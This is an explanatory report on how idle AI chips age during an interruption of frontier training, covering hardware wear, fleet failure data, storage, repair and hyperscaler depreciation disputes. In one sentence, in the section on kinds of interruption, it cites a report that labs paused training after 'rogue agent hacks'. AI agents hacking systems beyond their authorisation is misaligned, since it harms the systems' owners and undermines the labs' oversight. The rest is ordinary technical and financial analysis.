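# How fast idle AI chips lose their value when AI development is interrupted

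## What happens to AI chips when frontier training stops?

Companies train and run AI models on accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Accelerators lose value as they age because some break and newer designs do the same work faster and with less electricity. While the industry keeps buying chips, this loss is mostly an accounting matter. Frontier training is the training of models at or near the largest scale anyone has reached. If it stops, the loss matters more widely because somebody may want to use the existing chips later, and it is far from obvious how many will still be worth using.

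An interruption is any period in which frontier training stops or slows sharply, whatever the cause. Accelerators that do no frontier training during that period count as idle compute, even if they are running other workloads.

### Training, inference and the hardware they need

Unlike an ordinary processor, a GPU does many calculations at once, according to the *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is stacked memory that sits next to the processor and feeds it data quickly. For large jobs, engineers wire many AI chips together into a cluster. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) identified xAI's Colossus as the leading cluster of March 2025. It had 200,000 chips, and its hardware cost about $7 billion, or about $35,000 per chip.

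A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts repeatedly until the model predicts its data well. In each round, the accelerators process different batches of data, calculate how each parameter should change (the gradients), exchange the results, and start the next round together. According to the survey *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025), training takes up memory with intermediate results, gradients and the records of the optimizer, the procedure that applies the corrections. For very large models, these can exceed one chip's memory, in which case engineers have to split them across many chips.

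Because the chips start each round of training together, one broken chip can hold up all the others. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), a paper from Meta and three other institutions, reports that failures and slow restarts at that scale left only 44% of the time for effective training. Restarting only the affected group of chips while the rest carried on raised the figure to 80%.

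Inference means running a finished model to answer requests. A training run takes weeks, whereas a user expects a reply within seconds, and *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) treats this difference as basic to chip design. The model first reads the whole prompt at once, which keeps the arithmetic units busy. It then writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to fetch parameters from memory, and it performs only about two operations per byte fetched, according to *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026). Memory speed therefore limits how fast the model writes, and most of a GPU's arithmetic units sit idle during this phase.

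Training benefits most from raw computing power and fast links across the whole cluster, while inference benefits most from memory and short delays. Google now designs a separate chip for each. Vahdat's *Our eighth generation TPUs* announces the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference, and Google Cloud describes a training system that joins 9,600 chips in a single unit. Both chips can still do either job, but each is more efficient at its own. The links between chips can matter more than the chips themselves. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. Such a group could serve text to users well but could not efficiently join a larger training run.

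### Three kinds of interruption

Training can stop while factories keep making chips. A government might order a pause, or companies might choose one. OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some training in mid-2026, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Anthropic has since delayed pre-training its next model until at least January 2027, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). During such an interruption, new and better chips keep arriving, and they either sit unused or go into other work.

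Alternatively, the supply of chips can fail while demand for training remains. This could happen because the supply chain is narrow. USCC notes that one Dutch firm, ASML, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines used to print the most advanced chips. A war, earthquake or export ban that hit a key supplier could stop deliveries for a long time. Existing accelerators would stay in use, and their owners would probably run them harder, but frontier training would slow because clusters could no longer grow.

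Finally, the money can run out. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that spending on AI chips and data centres will approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026. This spending already consumes most of the operating profits of the hyperscalers, the largest data-centre operators, such as Amazon and Microsoft. Epoch AI sees no guarantee that it will keep growing rapidly after 2026. In a slump, chip owners would lose customers and chip factories would lose orders at about the same time.

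A real interruption would probably mix these scenarios. The essay *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* points out that AI is one of the main markets for GPUs and the only one for TPUs, so a ban on AI progress would slow the development of new chips. This is a fair objection to any scenario in which training stops but chipmaking is unaffected. Its strength depends on how much chip demand comes from frontier training, and that share is smaller than one might think. Epoch AI judges that the five developers with the most computing power (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier labs inside Google and Meta) together used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

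Even those companies use much of their hardware for work other than frontier training. OpenAI split its computing power in 2025 about equally between inference and R&D, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and in 2024 most of its R&D computing went to experiments rather than final training runs. If the other four developers divide their chips similarly, halting all research and training at the five companies would free less than a quarter of the world's stock. Halting only the largest runs would free far less. A pause in training would therefore leave most of today's demand for chips in place, at least at first. Investors might still lose confidence, since much of what they are paying for is future growth.

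### What an idle chip does all day

Owners can store a chip, leave it switched on but unused, or give it other work.

Stored chips sit without power, in a warehouse or in servers that nobody has switched on. There are always some, even in a boom, because installation takes time. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100s, a GPU that analysts use as a unit of measurement. About 16 million of these were running if chips go into use three months after their sale, or about 12 million if the delay is six months. If an interruption began at such a time, a fifth or more of the world's AI chips would not yet have been used.

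A chip left on but unused draws some electricity and earns nothing. However, it can return to work almost immediately, and its owner finds out when it breaks. Leaving chips on makes sense for a pause of days or weeks, but it is expensive over years.

Most owners would want to move their chips to other work, most obviously inference. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, considers how companies could use the computing power freed by a government-ordered pause. They could sell inference on their existing models or do safety research. In the strictest version of the proposal, only inference for outside customers would be legal, and any chip not needed for that would have to sit idle. The rules of a pause can therefore determine whether a chip is used or idle, whatever its owner prefers.

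### Hardware overhang

A hardware overhang is computing power that builds up without being used for frontier training and that developers could apply at once when training resumes. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* uses the term in an older sense, for a situation in which there is already enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems by the time someone writes the software. The post *Taboo “compute overhang”* found no agreed meaning and suggested that the best candidate was that the largest training runs could quickly be scaled up. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* proposes measuring this in orders of magnitude of training compute. Some people have argued against pausing because it could create an overhang. Counting the chips built during the pause is only a first step in assessing that argument, because some of them will have aged out of use.

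### Three measures of ageing

"Aged" can mean that a chip no longer works, that it can no longer earn much or be resold for much, or that it is no longer good enough for frontier training. People often confuse these meanings, which causes much of the disagreement about how long AI chips last. For example, an engineer who says a GPU runs for many years and an investor who says it is worth little after three years may both be right.

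Take an imaginary accelerator, bought new five years ago for what was then the largest cluster in the world.

It still works. It starts up, passes its diagnostic tests and calculates as fast as on its first day.

A five-year-old chip has enough memory for smaller models, and there are customers for those, so its owner can rent it out for more than the electricity costs. The margin is thin because newer chips are much more efficient. Pilz and colleagues found that the computing power leading clusters get from each watt grew by a factor of 1.34 a year, almost entirely because of better chips. Over five years that compounds to a little more than four, so the old chip uses about four times as much electricity as a new one for the same calculation. Its rental price also depends on demand for chips, so it doesn't always fall as the chip ages. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of GPUs rose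 by about 30% in 2026.

An old cluster stops being good enough for frontier training as newer ones outperform it, even if nothing in it has changed. Pilz and colleagues count a system as an AI supercomputer only if it has at least 1% of the leading system's performance when it first starts up. They found that the performance of leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025, about equally from faster chips and from larger numbers of them. At that rate, a leading system has about 1% of the new leader's performance after five years, because the new leader's chips are about ten times as fast and it has about ten times as many of them.

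Individual machines stray from this trend. Summit, the US government supercomputer that led in 2019, still had nearly 2% of the leading machine's performance six years later because it was unusually large for its time.

An owner can sometimes use ten old chips in place of each new one. But ten times as many chips means many more failures in a job that usually needs every chip working at once, and more traffic over links that are also five years old. It also takes far more electricity, which may be the scarcest resource on the site. Fitness for frontier training therefore depends on the whole stock of chips and the cluster around it, and can't be determined by testing chips one at a time.

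It is also relative to what people attempt when they resume. A cluster that could train the best model of 2026 will be able to train the same model in 2030, if its parts still work. What may have moved is the standard, and the standard moves only if someone, somewhere, has better hardware by then. This is why the cause of an interruption matters so much:

| Kind of interruption | Do chips still wear out? | What happens to their earnings and resale price? | Do they fall further behind for frontier training? |
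|---|---|---|---|
| Training stops, chip production continues | Yes, at a pace that depends on how owners use them | They fall as newer chips arrive, though demand for inference props them up | Yes |
| Chip production or supply stops | Yes, and replacements run short | They hold up or rise while chips are scarce | Hardly, once the last deliveries are in |
| Demand or finance collapses | Yes, though more slowly if owners switch them off | They fall, perhaps steeply, for old and new chips alike | Yes, but more slowly, as companies develop and buy fewer new ones |

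Wear is the only kind of ageing that continues in every row. The entries on earnings are the least certain. For example, engineers could keep making inference more efficient during a pause on training, a possibility that AI Futures Project counts among the weaknesses of its own proposal. An old chip could then serve more requests per hour than it did when new, which might slow the fall in its price. But the same demand might also need fewer chips, in which case the oldest would be the first to fall idle.

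## How long do AI chips physically last, in use and in storage?

Most data-centre GPUs probably still work after five years of use. The failure rates of one university cluster imply that 96% to 98% would. Those rates are based on only six failed cards, though, and a very pessimistic reading of Meta's training records gives 64%. The evidence is weak for the popular claim that AI chips last three years at most. How long chips last in storage is harder to judge, because the fleet data all come from machines that were running.

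### How a working chip wears out

A chip has no moving parts, but current, voltage and heat slowly change the materials inside it. The wires in a modern processor are so thin that the electrons flowing through them push metal atoms along, which engineers call electromigration. Over years, a gap can open in the wire, or displaced metal can touch the wire next to it. Engineers estimate how long this takes with Black's equation:

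median life = A × j^(−n) × exp(E / kT)

Here j is the current density, T is the absolute temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant and E is the energy an atom needs to move. A and n come from testing. Because temperature is in the exponent, small temperature differences matter. If E is 0.7 electronvolts, a common assumption for chip failures, a wire at 70 °C wears out about twice as fast as one at 60 °C.

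Transistors age as well. The voltage that switches a transistor on also traps electric charge in its insulating layer, which gradually slows the transistor. Chipmakers leave some spare speed to allow for this, but once it runs out, the chip starts making errors unless its owner runs it more slowly. Occasionally the insulating layer breaks down and the transistor fails. Heat speeds up most of these processes too.

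Solder, by contrast, is damaged more by changes in temperature than by heat itself. The silicon, its package and the circuit board expand by different amounts as they warm up, which strains the joints between them. After enough heating and cooling, a joint cracks. By a common rule of thumb, doubling the temperature swing cuts the number of swings a joint survives to about a quarter. Large training runs produce many swings because all the chips pause and restart together. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes tens of thousands of GPUs changing their power draw at the same time, enough to shift a data centre's demand by tens of megawatts.

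Memory faults can be temporary, as when a stray particle flips a bit in a healthy cell, or permanent, as when the cell itself is defective. Error-correcting codes can repair one wrong bit in a group. If two are wrong (a double-bit error), the codes can detect the error but not repair it. Recent GPUs then replace the faulty row of memory with a spare. According to NVIDIA's documentation, an A100 or H100 can do this up to 512 times, and each replacement is permanent.

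Newer chips may use up their spare memory rows faster, since they carry more memory. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, studied Delta, a research cluster at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. Its H100s have 96 GB of memory each and its A100s mostly 40 GB, but both have the same number of spare rows. On average, an H100 had an uncorrectable memory error about once every 10 years, and an A100 about once every 32 years. In 146 days, eight swaps on the H100s also failed for lack of spare rows, compared with none on the A100s in 895 days.

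### A crashed job is not a dead chip

The most widely quoted failure figures come from the training of Llama 3. The run used 16,384 H100s, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper on network faults. During 54 days of the run, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them and faulty HBM caused 72. (Meta's paper gives the 148 as 30.1% of the total, but 148 of 419 is 35%.) The rest had other causes, including software bugs, network cables and power supplies.

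If each of those 220 GPU and HBM interruptions had killed a chip, the death rate would have been about 9% a year. But Meta was recording why jobs stopped, and a GPU that hangs may work perfectly after a reset. One bad GPU can also stop a job several times before anyone removes it. Meta's staff had to intervene significantly only three times, and automated systems handled the rest. More than three chips may still have died, because software can drop a broken server from a job and leave it for a technician to look at later. The true death rate for the run was probably well below 9%, but we can't tell from these records how far below.

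Delta's records are more useful here because Cui and colleagues counted errors and replacements separately. Over 895 days, the cluster's 448 A100s logged 14,821 critical errors, and the operators replaced four cards, or about one for every 3,700 errors. Over 146 days, the 608 H100s logged 1,821 errors, and the operators replaced two cards.

Most errors needed at most a reset or a reboot. In one incident, a small control processor on an A100 stopped responding and the user's job failed. The server was out of action for 23 hours while the operators waited for other jobs to finish and rebooted it, but the GPU then returned to service. When an error in the links between A100s hit a running job, the job failed only about half the time.

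Dividing replacements by time in service gives an annual replacement rate of 0.36% for Delta's A100s and 0.82% for its H100s. Only four A100s and two H100s were replaced, which is too few to conclude that H100s fail twice as fast. The true annual rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 0.9% for the A100s and from 0.1% to 3% for the H100s.

Delta also strains its chips less than a frontier training cluster does. Its A100s were busy only about half the time, and about three quarters of its users' jobs ran on a single GPU. On the other hand, its H100s were nearly new, and new electronics often fail at a higher rate at first because some units are weak.

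### From a failure rate to a surviving stock

If a chip's chance of dying is the same in every year, the share of a stock still working after t years is

S(t) = exp(−λt)

where λ is the annual death rate. For five years at 0.82%, λt is 0.041, and exp(−0.041) is 0.96.

| Annual death rate | Where the rate comes from | Working after 3 years | Working after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36% | Delta's A100s, four replacements | 99% | 98% |
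| 0.82% | Delta's H100s, two replacements | 98% | 96% |
| 9% | Llama 3, if every GPU or HBM interruption killed a chip | 76% | 64% |

At 3% a year, the top of the plausible range for Delta's H100s, 86% would work after five years.

The formula wrongly assumes that a five-year-old chip is no more likely to fail next month than a new one. Many products have some early failures, then a long period with few, then more as parts wear out. Delta's records cover less than two and a half years for its A100s and less than five months for its H100s, so we need data from older machines to tell whether failures rise in the fourth or fifth year.

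### Titan, Summit and Jean Zay

The best long record comes from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee that ran from 2012 to 2019 with 18,688 Nvidia GPUs. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) analysed the 19,319 GPUs that the laboratory installed before 2016. Of these, 4,220 (22%) failed, 3,093 with a double-bit memory error and 1,127 by losing their connection to the server.

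The failure rate changed over time. Many failures came at around three and a half years, and memory errors peaked at a different age. A constant λ would have overestimated failures in Titan's first three years and underestimated them in the next two.

*Learning from Five-year Resource-Utilization Data of Titan System*, by Wang, Oral and colleagues, traces most of the wave of GPU failures between late 2015 and early 2017 to a manufacturing defect. The GPU boards contained a resistor that was not protected against sulphur. Silver sulphide formed on it and eventually broke the circuit, and the only remedy was to replace the GPU.

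A forecast for a stock dominated by one GPU model should allow some chance of a defect like Titan's. Today's accelerators presumably don't have that particular resistor, but a stock of AI chips consists of a few designs in very large numbers, so a bad component in one design could affect hundreds of thousands of chips at about the same age. The survival formula doesn't account for this because it treats each chip's failure as independent of the others.

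Even with the defect, Titan's GPUs failed at an average rate of only roughly 4% a year. That figure comes from dividing the 4,220 failures by the more than 100,000 GPU-years of data in *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020). The rate would be higher for the older batch alone. At a steady 4% a year, 82% of chips would survive five years. The estimate could be too high, because some of the recorded failures may not have been permanent, or too low, because the laboratory removed many GPUs before they could fail.

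Heat clearly reduced GPU survival. Cold air entered Titan's cabinets at the bottom, and *SSH-Net* (2026), a reanalysis of the same data, finds that GPUs in the top cage survived less well than those in the bottom cage. In its summary of the 2020 study, Oak Ridge National Laboratory also reports that failures correlated strongly with how much the scheduling system used each GPU.

Data from Summit, Titan's successor, complicate this. *Understanding GPU Memory Corruption at Extreme Scale* (Oles, Schmedding and colleagues, 2024) examined double-bit errors on Summit's 27,648 Nvidia V100s. It linked the errors to high power draw, over both short and long periods, but found no significant correlation with higher temperatures. Summit's chips were water-cooled, so their temperatures may have varied too little to show an effect. Memory errors are also only one kind of failure, and most don't kill a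 GPU. Still, lowering the power limit on old chips, as well as keeping them cool, would probably help them last longer.

GPUs in France's Jean Zay supercomputer do intensive computing for five to six years and are busy 85% to 94% of that time, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré, 2026). The operators then move them to lighter work for several more years. The paper therefore spreads the carbon emissions from making the compute nodes over a ten-year lifetime.

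This practice doesn't show what share of GPUs survive, and some presumably fail. It must also be based on earlier generations of GPUs, since Jean Zay's H100s only arrived in 2024. But no computing centre could plan this way if most of its GPUs failed by their third year.

### The "three years at most" claim

Kshirsagar's *Lifespan of AI Chips* puts the useful lifespan of AI chips at one to three years, while companies assume five to six years in their accounts. Part of the argument concerns obsolescence rather than physical wear. The evidence for physical wear is an unnamed Google architect's assessment that GPUs running at 60% to 70% utilisation survive one to two years, and three at most.

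Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, traced the claim from the news site Tom's Hardware to a tweet by Tech Fund, a pseudonymous technology investor. The tweet quoted an anonymous "GenAI principal architect" at Google as saying of heavily used chips, "I think the lifespan will be three years at most". Goedecke guesses from the look of the screenshots that the quote came from Tegus, a company that pays industry insiders for interviews. If so, the architect had an incentive to sound sure.

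Regardless of who the architect was, the quote includes no failure count or fleet size and doesn't define "lifespan." An engineer at Google might well see working GPUs retired after three years because something better has become available.

The claim also fits the failure data poorly. Even the pessimistic 9% rate leaves 76% of chips working after three years. If 95% of chips died within three years at a constant rate, a cluster the size of Meta's would lose more than 2,000 chips in 54 days. Meta had a total of 220 interruptions from GPUs and HBM in that time.

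Older fleets are better evidence than Meta's, because Meta's chips were fairly new and would not show whether chips wear out suddenly in their third year. Jean Zay's operators keep their GPUs far busier than 60% to 70% and still get five to six years of hard use out of them. Goedecke also mentions that Google has reported running eight-year-old TPUs at full utilisation, and that the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server. Both companies have an interest in their hardware seeming durable, and neither statement includes how many individual chips failed, but they do show that some AI chips last much longer than three years.

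Goedecke's own evidence comes mainly from Titan. Reading from a chart in the 2020 study, he finds that more than 95% of GPUs in the well-cooled bottom cage survived three years. His six-year figures are a better test, because the first big wave of failures came just after three years. Six-year survival ranged from just over 60% to more than 90%, depending on where in the cage the GPU sat. Even the low end is well above what a three-year maximum lifespan would allow.

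The best remaining argument for short lives is that newer accelerators may be less durable than Titan's. A Titan GPU drew up to 235 watts and an H100 draws up to 700, and denser packages are harder to cool. Cui and colleagues suspect that heat trapped in taller memory stacks is one reason the H100's memory has more errors. The H100s that companies bought in 2023 turned three during 2026, so their owners now have the records needed to settle the question.

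### What stops when the power goes off

Switching a chip off stops much of its wear. Electromigration stops because no current flows, and the transistors stop ageing because no voltage is applied to them. Some of the damage to the transistors also reverses. The solder joints are under less stress because only changes in the surrounding temperature heat and cool them.

A chip that is on but unused gets only part of this benefit, because it runs cooler than a busy one but still has voltage on its circuits. Wang and colleagues note that Titan's GPUs didn't have to be in active use to fail, since current in the faulty resistors was enough. Switching the GPUs off might not have saved them either, because the silver in the resistors tarnishes in sulphurous air with or without electricity.

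Some chemical changes continue in any warehouse. An earlier edition of a widely used storage standard, SAE International's *Long Term Storage of Electronic Devices*, excludes tin whiskers, plating diffusion and intermetallics from its scope because they happen regardless of storage conditions. Tin whiskers are fine metal hairs that grow from tin-plated surfaces and can short-circuit neighbouring contacts. Plating diffusion is the slow mixing of metal layers, and intermetallics are compounds, often brittle, that form where solder meets another metal. Cool storage slows the mixing of metals but doesn't stop it.

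Damage from moisture and corrosion depends much more on the owner. Plastic packages absorb water from the air, and damp air corrodes exposed metal, particularly if it contains salt or sulphur. Water can also condense on cold equipment when it enters a warm room. Storage standards exist largely to prevent this kind of damage. The SAE standard and IEC's *Electronic components* (2017), which covers how stored parts deteriorate, both define long-term storage as anything over 12 months. SAE International's latest edition, *Long-Term Storage (LTS) of Electronic Devices* (2025), covers complete electronic assemblies as well as individual parts.

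*Long-Term Storage of Electronic Components and Compositions*, an article in the trade publication I-Connect007, reports that most components can't be stored for more than a few years without very special handling. It adds that carmakers, railways and aircraft manufacturers have to guarantee spare parts for 10 or even 20 years, so they buy parts in advance and store them. Long storage is therefore possible with preparation, but a company that suddenly loses its funding and shuts a data centre has not prepared.

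Other parts of an AI rack can also deteriorate while it sits idle. Many new racks use liquid cooling, with pumps, hoses, seals and metal plates through which coolant flows. The coolant's additives against corrosion and microbes lose their effect over time, and if the liquid stands still for years, deposits or microbial growth can block the narrow channels. Draining the system helps only if the owner also dries it, because damp metal corrodes quickly in air. Seals can shrink and then leak onto servers worth hundreds of thousands of dollars at the first refill. Some types of capacitor in power supplies also deteriorate when they go without voltage for a long time.

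Restarting a chip adds some strain. Its temperature might swing by 50 °C between being off and running at full load, compared with perhaps 10 °C for a brief pause in training. By the rule of thumb for solder, the large swing does about 25 times as much damage. One large swing after a three-year shutdown is trivial compared with the many thousands of small ones in normal use. An owner who switched a cluster off every evening to save electricity would put the chips through about 1,800 large swings in five years, which might matter.

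The failure rates for Titan, Summit, Delta and Meta's cluster come from machines in operation, so applying them to racks that have been switched off for years is guesswork. Chips in dry, clean storage seem likely to fail less often than chips in use. A liquid-cooled rack that nobody drained might need weeks of repair even if its chips are fine. The sensible way to find out would be to restart a small sample every year or so, while there is still time to fix any problems.

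### Repair when nobody makes the part

A dead GPU is normally a minor expense because the owner can order another, but replacements can become scarce once the manufacturer moves on to newer products. *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan* (Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues) reports that the operators of the Titan supercomputer had replaced roughly 8,500 of its 18,688 GPUs by early 2017. They wanted to replace all of them, but Nvidia no longer made the part, so they rationed the replacements using Nvidia's analysis of which GPUs were most likely to fail. Chip factories were running normally at the time, so the same kind of shortage could occur during a pause in training that leaves chip production untouched.

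The number of spares an owner needs depends heavily on the failure rate. Keeping 100,000 chips running for five years would take about 1,800 spares at a failure rate of 0.36% a year, about 4,100 at 0.82% and about 45,000 at 9%. The last figure is larger than the number of original chips that would fail, because some spares would fail too. An owner could easily buy 4,000 spares in advance, but hardly any owner would buy 45,000.

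Without spares, a dead chip can also make the working chips in its server less useful. Many AI servers hold eight GPUs, and failures occur roughly at random among them. After five years at an annual failure rate of 0.82%, 96% of chips would work, but only 72% of eight-chip servers would have eight working chips. At 9% a year, 3% of servers would. If the GPUs are on removable modules, technicians can recover most of the loss by moving working GPUs out of damaged servers to make a smaller number of complete ones. This takes labour, and each move risks damaging a connector.

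Repairing the accelerator itself is much harder. Its processor and memory share one sealed package, so a failed memory stack usually requires replacing the whole module. In Delta's H100 servers, the CPU and GPU are also tightly integrated into one unit. Cui and colleagues think this design is one reason those servers had fewer connection faults than the A100 servers. But with this design, a fault in either the CPU or the GPU can make the other unusable.

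Titan also showed that a modest number of bad GPUs can make a machine less useful for its biggest jobs. When the failures were at their worst, some users reserved one or two spare nodes, and others ran smaller jobs in the hope of avoiding the bad GPUs, according to Wang and colleagues. Among jobs that needed at least 10,000 of Titan's nodes, the share using GPUs fell from 58% in 2015 to 42% in 2016, then rose to 78% in 2017, the year the wave of failures ended.

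## How do cloud companies decide how long their chips last, and who disputes it?

Each cloud company chooses its own estimate of how long its chips will last, and its auditors check that it can support the choice. Most hyperscalers now spread the cost of their servers over five to six years, up from three or four in 2020. Michael Burry, the investor made famous by *The Big Short*, believes AI chips last only two to three years, which would mean the companies are overstating their profits. His estimate is probably too low. However, even if six years is right, the usual accounting method can make a fast-growing company look more profitable than it is, and it wasn't designed to show what an idle chip could still do.

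A company doesn't subtract the whole price of a chip from its profit in the year of purchase. It estimates the chip's useful life, the number of years over which it expects to use the chip, and charges part of the cost in each of them. Under straight-line depreciation it charges the same amount every year:

annual charge = (cost − residual value) / useful life

The residual value is what the company expects to get for the chip at the end of its useful life. If that is zero, a $40,000 chip adds $6,667 a year to the company's expenses over six years, or $13,333 a year over three. Either way, the company has already paid its supplier $40,000 and the yearly expenses add up to that amount, so a longer life only moves some of them to later years. The chip's book value is the part of its price that the company has not yet recorded as an expense. After three years, that is $20,000 on the six-year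 schedule and zero on the three-year one.

### From three years to six

Companies base their estimates on internal studies of how long they keep equipment. Deep Quarry, a newsletter on company filings, quotes Amazon as saying it finished its latest study in the last quarter of 2024. Outsiders see only the result and a sentence or two of explanation. When Amazon lengthened its estimate in 2022, it credited improvements in its hardware, software and data-centre designs, according to Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*, a collection of excerpts from the filings. Microsoft gave a similar reason that year, saying it had invested in software that let it run its equipment more efficiently.

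These are the main changes the companies have disclosed since 2020. CoreWeave, a much smaller company that rents out Nvidia GPUs, is included because AI chips make up most of its business.

| Company | Takes effect | Equipment | Change in useful life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | January 2020 | Servers | 3 to 4 years |
| Amazon | January 2022 | Servers; networking | 4 to 5 years; 5 to 6 years |
| Amazon | January 2024 | Servers | 5 to 6 years |
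| Amazon | January 2025 | A subset of servers and networking | 6 to 5 years |
| Alphabet | January 2021 | Servers; some networking | 3 to 4 years; 3 to 5 years |
| Alphabet | January 2023 | Servers; some networking | 4 to 6 years; 5 to 6 years |
| Microsoft | July 2020 | Servers; networking | 3 to 4 years; 2 to 4 years |
| Microsoft | July 2022 | Servers and networking | 4 to 6 years |
| Microsoft | July 2026 | Data centres and offices | 15 to 25 years |
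| Meta | Second quarter of 2022 | Servers | 4 to 4.5 years |
| Meta | Late 2022 | Non-AI servers | 4.5 to 5 years |
| Meta | January 2025 | Most servers and networking | 5 to 5.5 years |
| Oracle | Fiscal 2023 | Servers | 4 to 5 years |
| Oracle | Fiscal 2025 | Servers and networking | 5 to 6 years |
| CoreWeave | 2023 | GPU servers | Now 6 years |

Hudson Labs' collection shows that Amazon's 2022 change cut that year's depreciation by $3.6 billion and that its 2024 change cut depreciation by another $3.2 billion.

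Most of these figures apply to servers in general rather than to AI servers. Data Center Frontier's *Meta Will Run its Servers For Up to 5 Years* reports that Meta left AI hardware out of its 2022 extension because it expected to have to update that hardware as AI methods changed. According to Hudson Labs' *Microsoft Extended Server Useful Life From 4 to 6 Years*, Microsoft discloses a range of two to six years for servers and network equipment. It gives no separate figure for GPUs, so critics who dispute a company's "six-year GPU life" may be disputing a number the company has never published.

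The notable depreciation changes of 2026 were for assets other than chips. Microsoft told investors in July that it would depreciate its data centres and offices over 25 years instead of 15. It expected almost no effect on operating income in the first year. The change had a larger effect on reported capital spending, because many future leases would move into a category that Microsoft leaves out of that figure. Microsoft therefore lowered its capital spending forecast for calendar 2026 to about $175 billion, although its investment plans had not changed.

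CTech reports that Meta extended the life of some non-AI servers to seven years in 2026 because memory chips were scarce. This suggests that a supply shock can lengthen useful lives by itself, since owners who cannot get replacements keep their old machines.

### Amazon and Meta move in opposite directions

In early 2025, Amazon and Meta announced opposite changes within days of each other. Amazon cut the estimated life of a subset of its servers and networking equipment from six years to five because, it said, technology was developing faster, particularly in AI. This added $1.4 billion to its depreciation for 2025. Amazon also took a charge of about $920 million in the last quarter of 2024 for equipment it had decided to retire early. Meta lengthened its estimate to 5.5 years and expected to save $2.9 billion in 2025.

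At the end of 2025, Amazon assumed its servers and networking equipment would last five to six years, so Meta's estimate of 5.5 years was in the middle of Amazon's range. The two companies ended up closer together than the headlines made it seem, though some commentators took their choices as proof that managers pick whatever number suits them.

The newsletter Behind the Balance Sheet found the amounts odd. Meta added six months to the assumed life of its equipment and saved $2.9 billion, while Amazon, which has a bigger asset base, cut twelve months and expected an extra charge of only about $1 billion. The difference is partly because Amazon made the change for only some of its equipment, while Meta made it for most.

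The rest comes from how a change of estimate works. The company leaves earlier years as reported and spreads the remaining book value over the remaining years, so a small extension has a large effect on old equipment. A $40,000 chip that is three years into a five-year life has $16,000 of book value left, or $8,000 a year for two years. Adding six months lowers the charge to $6,400 a year, a cut of a fifth. For a one-year-old chip, the same extension cuts the charge by only a ninth.

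Meta's servers and network assets had cost $68.4 billion by the end of 2024, according to edgar.tools' *Meta Platforms, Inc. PP&E Disclosure* (2026). Spread evenly over five years, that is $13.7 billion a year, and a fifth of that annual amount is $2.7 billion. Meta's figure therefore looks about right for a fleet with many three-year-old machines, and rather high for a younger fleet.

### Burry's $176 billion

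In November 2025, Burry accused Meta, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle of depreciating Nvidia GPUs over five to six years when, he said, their economic life was two to three. He called the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". *The $176 Billion Accounting Question at the Heart of the AI Boom* (Friedman, 2026) repeats the accusation and Burry's estimate that depreciation would be $176 billion too low between 2026 and 2028.

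The $176 billion total implies chip purchases of roughly $176 billion a year for all five companies together, if they spend the same amount at the start of each of the three years and the chips last three years instead of six. By the end of 2028, the gap would be half the price of the first year's chips, a third of the second year's and a sixth of the third year's, which adds up to one year's purchases.

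If Burry is right about how long the chips last, his total is probably too low, because spending has grown since he estimated it. Microsoft alone spent $41 billion in the quarter to June 2026, about two thirds of it on short-lived assets, mainly processors and GPUs. At that rate, it would spend more than $100 billion a year on short-lived assets.

Companies disclose changes to their chips' estimated useful lives, and US rules treat these as revised estimates rather than corrections of errors, as National Law Review's *The Useful Lives of GPUs* (2025) explains. The estimates must be supportable and auditable. To prove fraud, Burry would have to show that managers knew their estimates were wrong, but the estimates could be wrong even if managers didn't know it.

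Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, gives the most careful reply to that second charge. Writing for The Footnotes Analyst, a site on financial reporting for investors, Cooper points out that both US and international rules define an asset's useful life as the period over which the particular company expects to use it. One company may replace its servers every three years while another runs the same model for six, and both can be reporting correctly.

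This answers the claim that the gap between Amazon and Meta is a sign of manipulation. It is a weaker response to Burry, who thinks all five companies have erred in the same direction.

Cooper's more useful point is that a company planning to sell its chips early should subtract the expected sale price before calculating depreciation. If it expects to sell a $40,000 chip for $20,000 after three years, it charges $6,667 a year, the same as a company that keeps the chip for six years and then throws it away. If it expects to get $12,000, the charge rises to $9,333. Shortening the period from six years to three doubles the annual charge, to $13,333, only if the company expects the chip to be worthless after three years.

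Resale prices were not that low when the dispute began. National Law Review cites December 2025 reporting that some H100s sold for less than half the price of new ones by their third year. By that measure, straight-line depreciation over six years is somewhat too slow, and straight-line depreciation to zero over three years is too fast.

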